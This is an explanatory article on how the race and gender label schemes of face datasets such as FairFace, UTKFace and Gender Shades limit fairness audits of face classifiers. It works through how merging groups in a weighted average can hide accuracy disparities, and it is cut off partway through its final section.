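# Coarse race and gender labels in face datasets and what they hide from fairness audits

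## What does a fairness audit of a face classifier measure, and why does it need group labels?

A face classifier is software that assigns an image of a face to one of a fixed list of categories, such as male or female. A fairness audit compares how well the classifier works for different groups of people, such as women and men or people of different races. Auditors sort the test images into these groups using labels chosen from a short list, called the label scheme. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2021), in *FairFace*, published a dataset of 108,501 face images for this purpose, with a label scheme of seven races and two genders. An audit can compare only the groups that its label scheme distinguishes, which limits what auditors can learn about the classifier.

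Companies sell face classifiers as online services. Amazon's Rekognition predicts gender, estimates an age range, and detects apparent emotions, beards and glasses, according to the AWS documentation page *FaceDetail*. AWS's *public class Gender* describes the gender output as a male/female prediction based on physical appearance in one image, best suited to aggregate statistics such as the share of women among a platform's users. Social scientists similarly use classifiers to estimate from photographs which groups are posting or protesting.

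Face recognition is a different technology from face classification. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that developers build categories into a classifier and that it works from a single image. A recognition system has no built-in categories for particular people. It converts two images into lists of numbers and compares the lists to produce a similarity score. If the score clears a threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person. A classifier errs by assigning the wrong category, while a recognition system errs by making a false match or missing a true one. A disparity in one technology is not direct evidence of a disparity in the other.

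### From labelled images to accuracy by group

An audit starts with a test set of images already labelled with the right answer and the group of the person shown. In August 2019, Kärkkäinen and Joo audited four commercial gender classifiers, from Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They drew 7,476 faces from FairFace, with equal numbers from each race, gender and age group, and left out people under 20 because their gender was often hard to tell from the picture. They ran every image through each classifier and sorted the images into fourteen groups, one for each combination of race and gender. They then calculated the accuracy in each group, which is the share of images for which the classifier's output matched the gender label.

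Amazon's service averaged 94.1% across the fourteen groups. It was right for 98.7% of Latino men and 90.1% of Black women.

Researchers call this procedure disaggregated evaluation. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) stresses that it involves many choices, some of which change the results. The 2019 audit contains an example. A service has to find a face before it can classify it, and Microsoft's failed to find nearly a fifth of them. If each missed face counts as an error, the service averages 80.6% and does better on White women (82.2%) than on White men (77.7%). If missed faces are left out, the same service on the same photographs averages 97.5% and does better on White men (99.8%) than on White women (97.3%).

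### Two measures of disparity

The simplest measure is the gap between the best and worst group. For Amazon's service that is 98.7 minus 90.1, or 8.6 percentage points.

Kärkkäinen and Joo also define a "maximum accuracy disparity", which uses a ratio in place of a difference. Write Ŷ for the classifier's output, Y for the correct label, and A for the group. The measure is then the largest value, over all pairs of groups j and k, of

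log [ P(Ŷ = Y | A = j) / P(Ŷ = Y | A = k) ]

The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the best group's accuracy to the worst group's. The result is zero when all groups have equal accuracy. The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but the published figures fit base 10, in which a value of 0.3 means that the best group's accuracy is about twice the worst group's.

Results should be compared using the same logarithm base. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same neural network on several datasets and tested each version on new images. The version trained on FairFace correctly classified 99.1% of Middle Eastern men and 87.3% of East Asian men, its best and worst groups. The ratio of these accuracies is 1.135, and its base-10 logarithm is the published figure of 0.055. The version trained on an older dataset, UTKFace, ranged from 97.8% down to 73.0%, which gives 0.127. Recalculating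 the FairFace figure with natural logarithms also gives 0.127, which would make two quite different models look equally uneven.

Both measures use accuracy, which can make a disparity look small when accuracy is high. Amazon's 8.6-point gap is a log ratio of only 0.040, but the service misclassified 9.9% of Black women and 1.3% of Latino men, so the error rate for Black women was more than seven times as high.

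In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible predictor can perform better for one group than for another when the two groups' data differ, and that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. Auditors can use a disparity to decide what to investigate, but they need more evidence to explain it.

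### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) set the pattern for later audits. Ngan and Grother (2015) at NIST had already assessed gender classifiers by gender, age group and ethnicity in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*. But that test used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

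They built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations are towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. The portraits were an easy test because the faces pointed forward and varied little in expression.

A dermatologist assigned the definitive skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type classification that dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race because racial categories vary between countries and over time, and because people within one category can look very different. They then merged the six types into two groups, lighter (I to III) and darker (IV to VI), partly because a judgement from a photograph can easily be off by one type. They based the male and female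 labels on names, titles and appearance, and acknowledged that such labels do not address transgender identities.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial gender classifiers. The error rates, in per cent, were these:

| System | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
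| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A coin toss would get half of the faces wrong. Two of the three products were wrong for more than a third of darker-skinned women, and made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. (The paper describes its error rate as one minus "positive predictive value", normally a statement about how reliable each output is. The figures fit together only as the share of each group's own faces that the system got wrong, which is how its discussion treats them.)

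An overall error rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by the size of each group. Darker women made up 21.3% of the parliamentarians, darker men 25.0%, lighter women 23.3% and lighter men 30.3%. For Microsoft:

0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3

The first term alone is 4.4, so about a fifth of the people account for some 70% of the errors. The weights also depend on the dataset, not the software. IJB-A, a US government benchmark that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, contained only 4.4% darker-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. With that mix, the same group error rates would have produced an overall error of about 2.2%. A vendor could have reported nearly 98% accuracy for a product that misclassified one in five darker-skinned women.

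Splitting the average by one label would have helped only partly. Face++'s weakness was confined to women and was worst for darker women, while darker men were its best group. Split by skin type alone, its error rates were 16.5% on darker faces and 4.7% on lighter ones, which suggests a general weakness on darker skin. Seeing the actual pattern took both skin-type and gender labels. Buolamwini and Gebru called such combinations intersectional groups.

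Errors this uneven distort results in the statistical uses that vendors recommend. If IBM's error rates from 2017 applied to a crowd of darker-skinned people, half of them women, the software would classify 65.3% of the women and 12.0% of the men as female, and would report that the crowd was 39% female.

Poor image quality is unlikely to be the main cause of the result. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were consistent and included both lighter- and darker-skinned members. Microsoft's classifier made no errors on men or lighter women in this group, but misclassified 23.8% of darker women. The comparison does not isolate the effect of skin colour, though, and Buolamwini and Gebru allowed that facial geometry or styles of presenting gender, if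 rare in the training data, might account for part of the difference.

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) criticizes press coverage of Gender Shades for generally failing to separate gender classification, which the study tested, from face recognition. Grother and colleagues made the same point when they set out to test recognition systems separately. IBM has since left the field and Microsoft decided to retire its gender classifier, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* by the Algorithmic Justice League, the advocacy group that Buolamwini founded. The group no longer distributes the portraits, many of which European data protection law now covers, so the 2017 figures are best read as a demonstration of the audit method.

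The method needed group labels. An earlier study by Farinella and Dugelay, which Buolamwini and Gebru cite, had sorted people into Caucasian and non-Caucasian and concluded that ethnicity had no effect on gender classification. With categories that broad, a system could fail badly on one non-Caucasian group and do well on the rest, and the non-Caucasian average might barely change. More detailed labels reveal other patterns. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020) tested five neural networks on FairFace's seven race categories. Most were right about 91% of the time overall. All five were least accurate on Black women, at 74.9% on average, and accuracy was highest for Middle Eastern men, a group that a lighter/darker split cannot identify.

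An audit can compare only the groups it has labels for. How large a disparity within a category such as "Asian" or "female" can be undetectable to audits that rely on that category? And what can an audit measure about people the dataset has no category for?

### The label as answer and the label as group

An audit uses one label, Y, as the correct answer for the classifier and another, A, as the group under which its errors are counted. When auditors test a gender classifier across races, Y is gender and A is race. A wrong gender label can make a correct output look like an error, while a wrong race label leaves the number of errors unchanged but moves an error into another group's total. Merging two races also leaves the outputs and errors unchanged, but it combines two totals that might have differed.

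Gender is often both the correct answer and the group label. In Gender Shades, for example, the label "female" defines the right answer for a portrait and also places it among the women. Kärkkäinen and Joo had to adjust their definition of fairness because of this overlap. Their first version holds true gender fixed and requires equal accuracy across races, so accuracy must be the same for women of every race, and the same for men of every race. This condition can't be applied when the groups are women and men, since there are no men among the women to compare, so they use plain accuracy in each group instead. If a person's gender label is wrong, the audit checks the output against the wrong answer and counts the result in the wrong group.

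An audit can also measure how accurately a model predicts race. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) asked models that answer questions about images to identify race and gender, using 142 FairFace images for each combination of the two. On tightly cropped faces, one model, MMaDA-MixCoT, identified gender correctly for 91.9% of men and 68.5% of women. The gap nearly disappeared when more of the background was visible. On the tight crops, the same model identified no Latino or Southeast Asian faces correctly by race. Two other models, LLaVA-1.5 and LaViDa-Dream, labeled between 73% and 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. Under a label scheme with one "Asian" category, all of these East Asian labels would have counted as correct.

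Atabuzzaman and Thomas caution that FairFace's race labels record what annotators perceived, so a model's accuracy on them measures how often it agreed with people who had looked at the same photographs.

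## Which race and gender categories do face datasets use, and where did they come from?

Researchers who build a face dataset choose its categories themselves, without a shared standard. For FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo started with a list from the US Census Bureau: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. Their final categories were White, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern, Indian, East Asian, and Southeast Asian.

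One change was to count Latino as a race, where US censuses had asked about Hispanic origin separately, as an ethnicity. Kärkkäinen and Joo define race by physical traits and ethnicity by shared culture, and they note that an Asian immigrant in Latin America can be ethnically Latino. They made Latino a race anyway because they think people can judge it from a face. The dataset would therefore probably give that immigrant one of its Asian labels.

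Kärkkäinen and Joo also split Asian into Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian, and gave Middle Eastern faces, which US statistics then counted as White, their own category. Their stated reason was that these groups "look clearly distinct". Their plot of random FairFace faces, arranged by the features that a recognition network extracts, supports this only in part, because the race groups were loosely separated. They attributed the loose separation partly to the network, which had probably learned from mostly White faces, and partly to the many atypical faces in the dataset.

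Kärkkäinen and Joo labelled faces by race rather than by skin colour, which Gender Shades used, arguing that race has many dimensions and skin colour only one. When they measured skin colour in their photographs, it did not help distinguish East Asian faces from White ones, and it also varies with lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that the Fitzpatrick scale, which they used to classify skin in Gender Shades, is coarse for the rest of the world because three of its six types can apply to people perceived as White.

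Kärkkäinen and Joo dropped the Native American and Pacific Islander categories because they found very few examples. They wanted similar numbers of faces for every race, which is hard when a group hardly appears in the source. Their sampling may have added to the scarcity. They first labelled 7,125 random faces from a large collection of Flickr photographs to estimate the racial make-up of each country's pictures, then drew more images from some countries than from others to keep White faces from dominating. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped drawing from Europe and from the United States, where most Native Americans and Native Hawaiians live.

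### From crowd judgements to labels

Kärkkäinen and Joo hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to label race, gender and age group. Three workers judged each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent the image to three more workers and discarded it if the new group did not agree either.

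This rule removes faces that workers find hard to classify much more often than others. Suppose that workers judge independently and that two matching answers are enough to keep a face in either round. If 90% of workers would put a face in one race and the rest would split evenly between two others, three workers have a 6 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1.35%, chance of giving three different answers. The chance of this happening twice is about 1 in 5,500. For a face that workers are equally likely to call White, Latino or Middle Eastern, the chance is 6 × (1/3)³, or 22%, in each round and about 5% over both. If workers spread their answers evenly over all seven races, the rule discards 37% of such faces. The remaining faces are therefore more typical of their categories than the original photographs.

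When workers are equally likely to give a face any of three race labels, the rule still keeps the face 95% of the time, and chance decides which label it gets. The rule removes no faces for uncertain gender, because three workers choosing between two options always produce a majority.

Kärkkäinen and Joo still found the labels noisy, so they trained a model on them, ran it on the same images, and rechecked by hand every image where its prediction differed from the label. Such a model learns what most faces with a given label look like, so its predictions tend to differ from the labels of atypical faces. Whenever a checker accepted the model's prediction, the face moved to the category whose typical members it resembled. Nobody rechecked a worker's wrong label if the model predicted the same one.

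Other teams have filtered labels more strictly. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) reports that the makers of PubFig, a celebrity dataset, kept only labels on which all three workers agreed. If each worker were equally likely to choose any of three labels for a face, that rule would discard eight in nine such faces.

Discarding disputed faces makes sense because an audit has to put each face in a group, and a label that no two people agree on is a poor basis for doing so. It can also shrink the disparity that the audit measures. In an invented example, a gender classifier is wrong on 5% of typical faces and 20% of faces whose race is hard to place. If hard-to-place faces make up 30% of one group and 5% of another, the true error rates are 9.5% and 5.75%. If the labelling removes half of the hard-to-place faces, the audit will find 7.6% and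 5.4%, and the gap will fall from 3.75 percentage points to about 2.3. FairFace's rule probably removes a smaller share. Estimating the real effect would take a count of the discarded faces in each group, which Kärkkäinen and Joo's account of the procedure does not include.

### A survey of 92 databases

Scheuerman and colleagues examined how other researchers had handled race and gender categories. They collected 277 papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019, listed the databases the papers mentioned, and read the documentation of 92 image databases.

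Of these, 33 had a race or gender label on every image; 25 had only summary figures, such as the share of women; and 34 had no information on either. All 33 labelled databases covered gender and 15 covered race. The 15 include the Gender Shades portraits and IBM's Diversity in Faces because Scheuerman and colleagues counted skin colour as race, so at most 13 used racial categories in the ordinary sense.

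Nearly every database labeled gender as male or female, or as man or woman. RAF-DB, a collection of facial expressions, also had an "unsure" label, which covered 5% of people. PubFig had labels for "male" and "attractive woman" but none for women in general.

Race labels varied widely between datasets. The Dutch Radboud Faces Database had two categories, Caucasian and Moroccan, which fit Dutch society better than most other societies. The 10k US Adult Faces Database had seven, including Hispanic, South Asian and "other". Its makers took these categories from questionnaires for Mechanical Turk workers. The documentation of MS-Celeb-1M, a celebrity database that Microsoft has withdrawn, listed "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" as all the major races in the world.

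Few teams explained how they chose or assigned their labels. For six of the 15 databases with race labels, the teams described how they assigned them, and for three of those six they also gave a source for the categories. For gender, teams described the labelling for four of 33 databases, and only the Gender Shades and Diversity in Faces teams justified their categories. One of the fuller accounts concerns MORPH, a database of photographs from public records, where 33 people had inconsistent race labels. The team resolved each case by using the label on most of the person's images, by agreeing among themselves on how the person looked, or by assigning "Other", for example to people of mixed race. This kept people in the dataset whom a stricter agreement rule might have removed.

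The survey gives equal weight to obscure and popular databases, and it predates the final publication of FairFace. Missing documentation also doesn't prove that the labels are bad. Many of the databases were made for face recognition, which can work without race or gender labels. The makers of FERET, a 1993 database, gave a similar reason, saying they cared most about performance on a large number of people. But auditors who reuse such a database have no way to find out what its labels mean.

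### Seven datasets compared

Auditors now use some datasets that were created for other purposes. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, introduced CelebA, about 200,000 pictures of 10,000 celebrities, to train software that describes faces. A professional company labeled each picture with forty yes-or-no attributes. One is "Male", so women are labeled "no" for that attribute. None of the attributes is a race, and the closest is "Pale Skin".

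Liu and colleagues labelled 13,233 news photographs with the same forty attributes to make a set called LFWA. They then labelled thirty more attributes by hand on its test images to make LFWA+. The race labels, which Kärkkäinen and Joo list as White, Black, Asian and Indian, must be among those thirty.

UTKFace came from research on ageing. Zhang, Song and Qi (2017) needed pictures of people of many ages to build the system described in *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder*, which makes a face look older or younger. The dataset's home page, AICIP's *UTKFace*, lists five race codes: White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others", which covers groups such as Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern. Kärkkäinen and Joo's comparison of datasets instead puts Middle Eastern faces in UTKFace's White category, so an auditor who relied on it would look for them in the wrong category.

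Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW) and Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) are test sets for face recognition. For RFW, Wang, Deng and colleagues took celebrity pictures from MS-Celeb-1M (*Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, 2018). They chose Asians and Indians by the nationality listed in Freebase, an online database, and used Face++ software to pick out Caucasians and Africans. They accepted a person only if the software gave most of that person's pictures the same race, which again favours typical faces. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, accordingly lists RFW's race labels as inferred. RFW has no gender labels, so *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models* (2022) used it only to compare ethnic groups.

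In *Face Recognition* (2020), Robinson, Livitz and colleagues modelled Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) on an earlier dataset of Asian, Black and White faces, and added Indian faces. Software proposed candidates based on their names and then their faces, and the researchers picked 100 people by hand for each combination of race and gender. A follow-up paper, *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021), adds that four experts checked the result and that the team defined each group by its most common physical features.

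| Dataset | Race options | Gender options | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | None | "Male": yes or no | Labelling company |
| LFWA+ | White, Black, Asian, Indian | "Male": yes or no | Labelling company; researchers for the thirty added attributes |
| UTKFace | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Others | Male, female | Software, then a check by one person |
| RFW | Caucasian, African, Asian, Indian | None | Nationality records or software, with some checks by hand |
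| BFW | White, Black, Asian, Indian | Male, female | Software, then selection by hand |
| Gender Shades | None (six skin types, merged into lighter and darker) | Male, female | Dermatologist for skin type; names, titles and appearance for gender |
| FairFace | White, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian | Male, female | Crowd workers, then checks by hand where a model disagreed |

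Four of the five datasets with race labels use nearly the same categories: White, Black, Asian and Indian, with small differences in naming and in whether they include "Others". Only FairFace has separate categories for Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian faces. None of the seven datasets has a category for Native Americans, Pacific Islanders or a third gender.

Robinson and colleagues defend the short list. They used a recognition network to find the closest match for every BFW face. When the match was the wrong person, that person nearly always belonged to the same race and gender group as the right one. They concluded that the categories, though hard to define, are meaningful for face recognition.

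The network separates these groups well, partly because the researchers had used face classifiers and typical features to pick people, so borderline faces were rare from the start. Separation between groups also does not mean that each group is uniform. Robinson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people sorting faces as Chinese, Japanese or Korean were right 38.89% of the time, barely better than guessing, while software did far better. A category such as East Asian can therefore look uniform to human annotators and still contain groups that a network can distinguish.

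### Continued use

New studies still use these lists. In *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which learn to connect pictures with text. For each of 33 healthcare jobs, they gave the models a phrase such as "Photo of a dentist" and looked at the 100 FairFace images that matched it best. They chose FairFace partly for its finer race labels.

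In their study, the label scheme also determines what counts as bias. Their score measures how far the 100 faces a model chooses depart from an equal split among the seven races. East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian are three of the seven categories, so when a model gets a perfect score, about 43% of its choices have one of those labels. If the dataset had a single category for East and Southeast Asians, the same 100 faces would no longer count as perfectly balanced.

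UTKFace is also in current use. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, September 2026) used 1,505 UTKFace images to test whether eight vision-language models draw unsupported conclusions about people in hiring, legal and medical settings. The sample had 622 White faces and 83 in "Other". Khazaie and colleagues list the two-way gender label and the mixed "Other" category as limitations inherited from the dataset.

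Recent papers also use the older datasets. *FAR-AMTN* (2026) reports results on CelebA and LFWA, and *Frequency Matters* (2025) relies on RFW, with further experiments on BFW. These examples show that a decision from 2014 or 2017 can still determine the groups in a study from 2026, though they don't measure what share of research depends on each dataset.

### The US standard since 2024

The government list that FairFace started from has since changed. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the race and ethnicity categories for federal statistics in Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. In March 2024, it issued the first major revision since 1997. OMB (2024) merged the questions on race and Hispanic origin into one that allows multiple answers, and added a "Middle Eastern or North African" category for people whom federal agencies had previously counted as White. The revision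 also requires agencies to collect more detail than the minimum categories, unless OMB agrees that the benefit would not justify the burden or privacy risk.

The federal list now has seven minimum categories, the same number as FairFace, but only four roughly match: White, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern. The federal list has one Asian category where FairFace has three. It also has categories for American Indians and Alaska Natives and for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, the groups that FairFace discarded.

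Federal surveys ask people about themselves and let them give more than one answer, while strangers assigned each FairFace image a single race. For the new Middle Eastern or North African category, Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, reports Pew Research Center estimates ranging from 3.1 to 5.2 million people in 2024. The estimates vary with how the researchers use ancestry, race and other answers, and none is based on appearance.

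By late 2026 the government had delayed the revision but not withdrawn it. OMB's chief statistician disclosed in December 2025 that the Trump administration had begun a new review of the standard, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported. In March 2026, OMB (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit plans for adopting it. Existing data collections must now comply by September 2029, six months later than the original deadline, according to the law firm Ogletree.

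In September 2026, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) separately proposed a rule to restrict demographic questions on the ten-yearly census, on the ground that the count should be "colorblind" and that race is an immaterial personal characteristic. In mid-November, Grossi's *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (2026) still described removing the race questions as a proposal, and relayed magazine editor Paul Starr's warning that it would leave gaps in national statistics. The rule would not alter any face dataset. But to turn group error rates into an estimate for the whole US population, auditors have to weight each group by its size, and the census is the main source for those sizes.

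## What happens to a measured disparity when groups are merged?

Merging two groups replaces their separate accuracy figures with a single average, weighted by group size, which can hide any difference between them. This happens when a dataset has a single category such as "Asian", or when auditors reduce a detailed label scheme to match a shorter one.

Most of the examples below use systems that Kärkkäinen and Joo tested in 2019. The published figures are too old to describe products on sale now, but they include every group's accuracy, so anyone can merge the groups and compare the results.

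### A merged accuracy is a weighted average

Suppose a test set has n₁ images of one group and n₂ of another, and the classifier gets c₁ and c₂ of them right. The separate accuracies are a₁ = c₁/n₁ and a₂ = c₂/n₂. The merged accuracy is

a = (c₁ + c₂) / (n₁ + n₂) = w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₂

where w = n₁/(n₁ + n₂) is the first group's share of the merged images.

Kärkkäinen and Joo tested commercial services on 534 images from each of fourteen groups. IBM's service was right for 480 images of East Asian women (89.9%) and 455 images of Southeast Asian women (85.2%), counting a missed face as an error. Under a single "Asian" label, it would have been right for 935 of 1,068 images of women, or 87.55%, and the audit would not show the gap of 4.7 percentage points between the two groups.

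When the groups differ in size, the merged figure is closer to the larger group's figure. Rearranging the formula gives a₁ − a = (1 − w)(a₁ − a₂), so the distance between a group's figure and the merged figure is proportional to the other group's share of the images. If one group supplies 90% of the images, the smaller group's figure is nine times as far from the merged figure as the larger group's.

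The 2019 preprint of FairFace reports both merged and separate results for its gender classifier on faces from news outlets' photographs. Accuracy was 96.7% for East Asian faces, 89.1% for Southeast Asian faces and 95.6% for all Asian faces. Solving the formula for w shows that about 85% of the Asian faces were East Asian, and the results for two other models on the same photographs give the same share. The merged error rate was 4.4%, while the rate for Southeast Asian faces was 10.9%, about two and a half times as high.

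The formula can also expose mistakes, because a merged group's accuracy must lie between the accuracies of its subgroups. For a model trained on CelebA and tested on photographs of protests, the preprint lists accuracies of 75.0% for East Asian faces, 83.3% for Southeast Asian faces and 89.2% for all Asian faces. The last figure is impossible, and it is probably a copying error because it matches the figure for Latino faces in the same row. The group shares implied by the other models' results give a corrected value near 77%.

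Averaging across image sources can hide a disparity even when the race groups are kept separate. On photographs from Twitter, the FairFace classifier did better on Southeast Asian faces (94.2%) than on East Asian ones (86.4%), the reverse of its results on news photographs. Averaged over the Twitter, news and protest photographs, the figures are 91.3% and 90.3%, so the two groups look nearly equal.

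In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) designed an audit to find losses of this kind. They divided faces by race, age, lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses, then looked for the combination on which a gender classifier did worst. In the most extreme case, accuracy for that combination was 26.43 percentage points below overall accuracy. Searching many small groups for the worst one will also turn up some bad results by chance, so they set a minimum group size to limit this.

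### What a merged figure leaves open

A reader who has only the merged accuracy and the group shares can still work out limits for each part. The first group's accuracy is lowest if the second group's is 100%, and highest if the second group's is zero. Since no accuracy can fall below 0 or exceed 1, a₁ must lie between

max(0, (a − (1 − w)) / w) and min(1, a / w)

For IBM's service and Asian women, a is 0.8755 and w is 0.5, so either group could have had any accuracy from 75.1% to 100%. The service made 133 errors on the two groups together. If all of them had fallen on one group, its error rate would have been 133/534, or 24.9%, which matches the lower limit of 75.1% accuracy. The merged accuracy would still have been 87.55%, but that group would have ranked below Black women, who had the lowest accuracy of the fourteen groups, at 75.8%.

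The limits are wider for small groups. A group that makes up a share w of the merged group can have an error rate of up to e/w, where e is the merged rate. Krishnan and colleagues counted 963 White women and 396 Middle Eastern women in FairFace's test images. If a dataset merged them and a classifier was wrong on 10% of the combined group, the error rate could be as high as 34% for the Middle Eastern women but only 14% for the White women. If the dataset's makers do not publish the shares, readers cannot calculate even these limits.

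Actual differences are often much smaller than these limits allow. Across the four commercial services, accuracy for East and Southeast Asians of the same gender differed by 0.7 to 4.7 points. Accuracy was lower for Southeast Asians in four of the eight comparisons and higher in the other four. Merging the two groups therefore concealed very little for some of these systems, but an auditor with only the merged figure could not have known which systems those were or which group had the lower accuracy.

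### When the best-to-worst gap shrinks

IBM's service was most accurate for Latino men, at 97.2%, and least accurate for Black women, at 21.4 points lower. Merging East and Southeast Asians leaves this gap unchanged because neither the best group nor the worst was Asian.

A merged group's accuracy is a weighted average of its parts' accuracies, so merging cannot raise the highest accuracy or lower the lowest, and the gap between them cannot widen. The gap narrows only if the merger includes the best or worst group, that group's accuracy differs from its partner's, and no other group ties with it. The same is true of the log ratio that Kärkkäinen and Joo call the maximum accuracy disparity.

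The table shows Kärkkäinen and Joo's results after five mergers of groups, with men and women kept separate. The two commercial services were tested on equal numbers of faces from each group. For the three models that Kärkkäinen and Joo trained, equal numbers are assumed.

| System | Groups merged | Lowest group before | Lowest group after | Gap in points | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | East Asian, Southeast Asian | Black women, 75.8% | Black women, 75.8% | 21.4 → 21.4 | 0.108 → 0.108 |
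| Face++ | East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian | Indian women, 77.0% | Black women, 80.5% | 21.1 → 17.6 | 0.105 → 0.086 |
| Model trained on CelebA | East Asian, Southeast Asian | East Asian men, 65.3% | Asian men, 71.1% | 30.5 → 24.8 | 0.166 → 0.130 |
| Model trained on UTKFace | White, Middle Eastern | Middle Eastern women, 73.0% | Indian women, 74.2% | 24.8 → 23.6 | 0.127 → 0.120 |
| Model trained on FairFace | White, Middle Eastern | East Asian men, 87.3% | East Asian men, 87.3% | 11.8 → 10.6 | 0.055 → 0.050 |

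The effect is largest for the CelebA model. East Asian men were its worst group, and accuracy was much higher for Southeast Asian men, at 76.8%. Merging the two raises the minimum accuracy and removes more than a fifth of the log ratio, but the result depends on each group's share of the men. If 85% of them were East Asian, the merged accuracy would be 67.0% and the log ratio would fall only to 0.155.

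Merging groups changes which one Face++ appears to serve worst. The service scores 77.0% on Indian women, but the US federal list counts Indians as Asian, and the average for all Asian women is 84.3%. An auditor using that list would conclude that Face++ does worst on Black women. A developer who used the audit to decide which faces to collect more of would have no reason to collect Indian ones.

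Counting Middle Eastern faces as White has a similar effect. The model trained on UTKFace was right for 73.0% of Middle Eastern women, its lowest figure for any group, and for 86.4% of White women. Merging the two produces a "White women" category with 79.7% accuracy. The overall gap shrinks by only 1.2 points because accuracy for Indian women is almost as low, at 74.2%. An auditor watching the gap would hardly notice the change, even though the results would no longer show the group with the lowest accuracy.

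In the last row, Middle Eastern men, who had the highest accuracy of any group under the FairFace model (99.1%), are merged with White men, which lowers the maximum to 97.9%. Merging these groups has a similar effect on the results of the five neural networks that Krishnan and colleagues trained on FairFace. On average, the networks were right for 95.3% of Middle Eastern men and 90.7% of White men. The merged accuracy, weighted by the number of test images in each group, is 92.6%, which reduces the gap between the best group and Black women from 20.4 points to 17.7.

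Whether a merger changes the measured gap can also depend on how auditors treat missed faces. If missed faces count as errors, merging East and Southeast Asians leaves the best-to-worst gap unchanged for all four commercial services. If auditors exclude them, Microsoft's lowest-scoring group is Southeast Asian men, at 95.7%, and the merger cuts Microsoft's gap from 4.1 points to about 3.7.

The rule applies only to the gap between the best and worst groups. The gap between a merged category and some other group can grow, shrink or change direction. The UTKFace model was more accurate for White women than for Latino women (82.1%), but merging Middle Eastern women into the White category lowers the category's accuracy below 82.1%.

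Merging groups can increase other summary measures. Kärkkäinen and Joo also report the standard deviation of accuracy across the fourteen groups. For IBM's service, merging East and Southeast Asians raises it from 0.061 to 0.065, because fewer groups remain near the middle and the extremes carry more weight. The same merger leaves another measure of disparity unchanged, although both are calculated from the same outputs.

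### Merging the correct answers

When auditors test how well a model predicts race, merging groups changes which predictions count as correct, so the merged group's accuracy is no longer an average of the separate groups' accuracies.

Kärkkäinen and Joo's race classifier, tested on the news photographs, correctly labelled 88.6% of East Asian faces and 15.2% of Southeast Asian faces. When the two groups were merged as "Asian", its accuracy was 91.8%, higher than for either group, because a Southeast Asian face labelled "East Asian" now counted as correct.

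To include these cases, the formula needs two more terms:

a = w(a₁ + m₁) + (1 − w)(a₂ + m₂)

m₁ is the share of the first group's faces that the model assigns to the second group, and m₂ is the reverse. East Asians make up 85% of the Asian faces, so the weighted average of the two accuracies is about 78%. The other 14 points of the merged group's accuracy come from confusions between the two groups, which no longer count as errors after merging.

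Merging groups therefore hides only the errors that confuse one merged group with another. Atabuzzaman and Thomas found that vision-language models tend to label Latino faces as White or Indian. Both answers would still be wrong if a dataset used a single Asian category. If it instead counted Latino faces as White, only the "White" answers would stop counting as errors.

### White and non-White

To compare models across FairFace, UTKFace and LFWA+ in their own paper, Kärkkäinen and Joo merged the seven races into four: White, Black, Asian and Indian. They explained this in a footnote but did not mention what happened to Latino faces, which fit none of the four groups. They then split the results into one table for White faces and one for everyone else.

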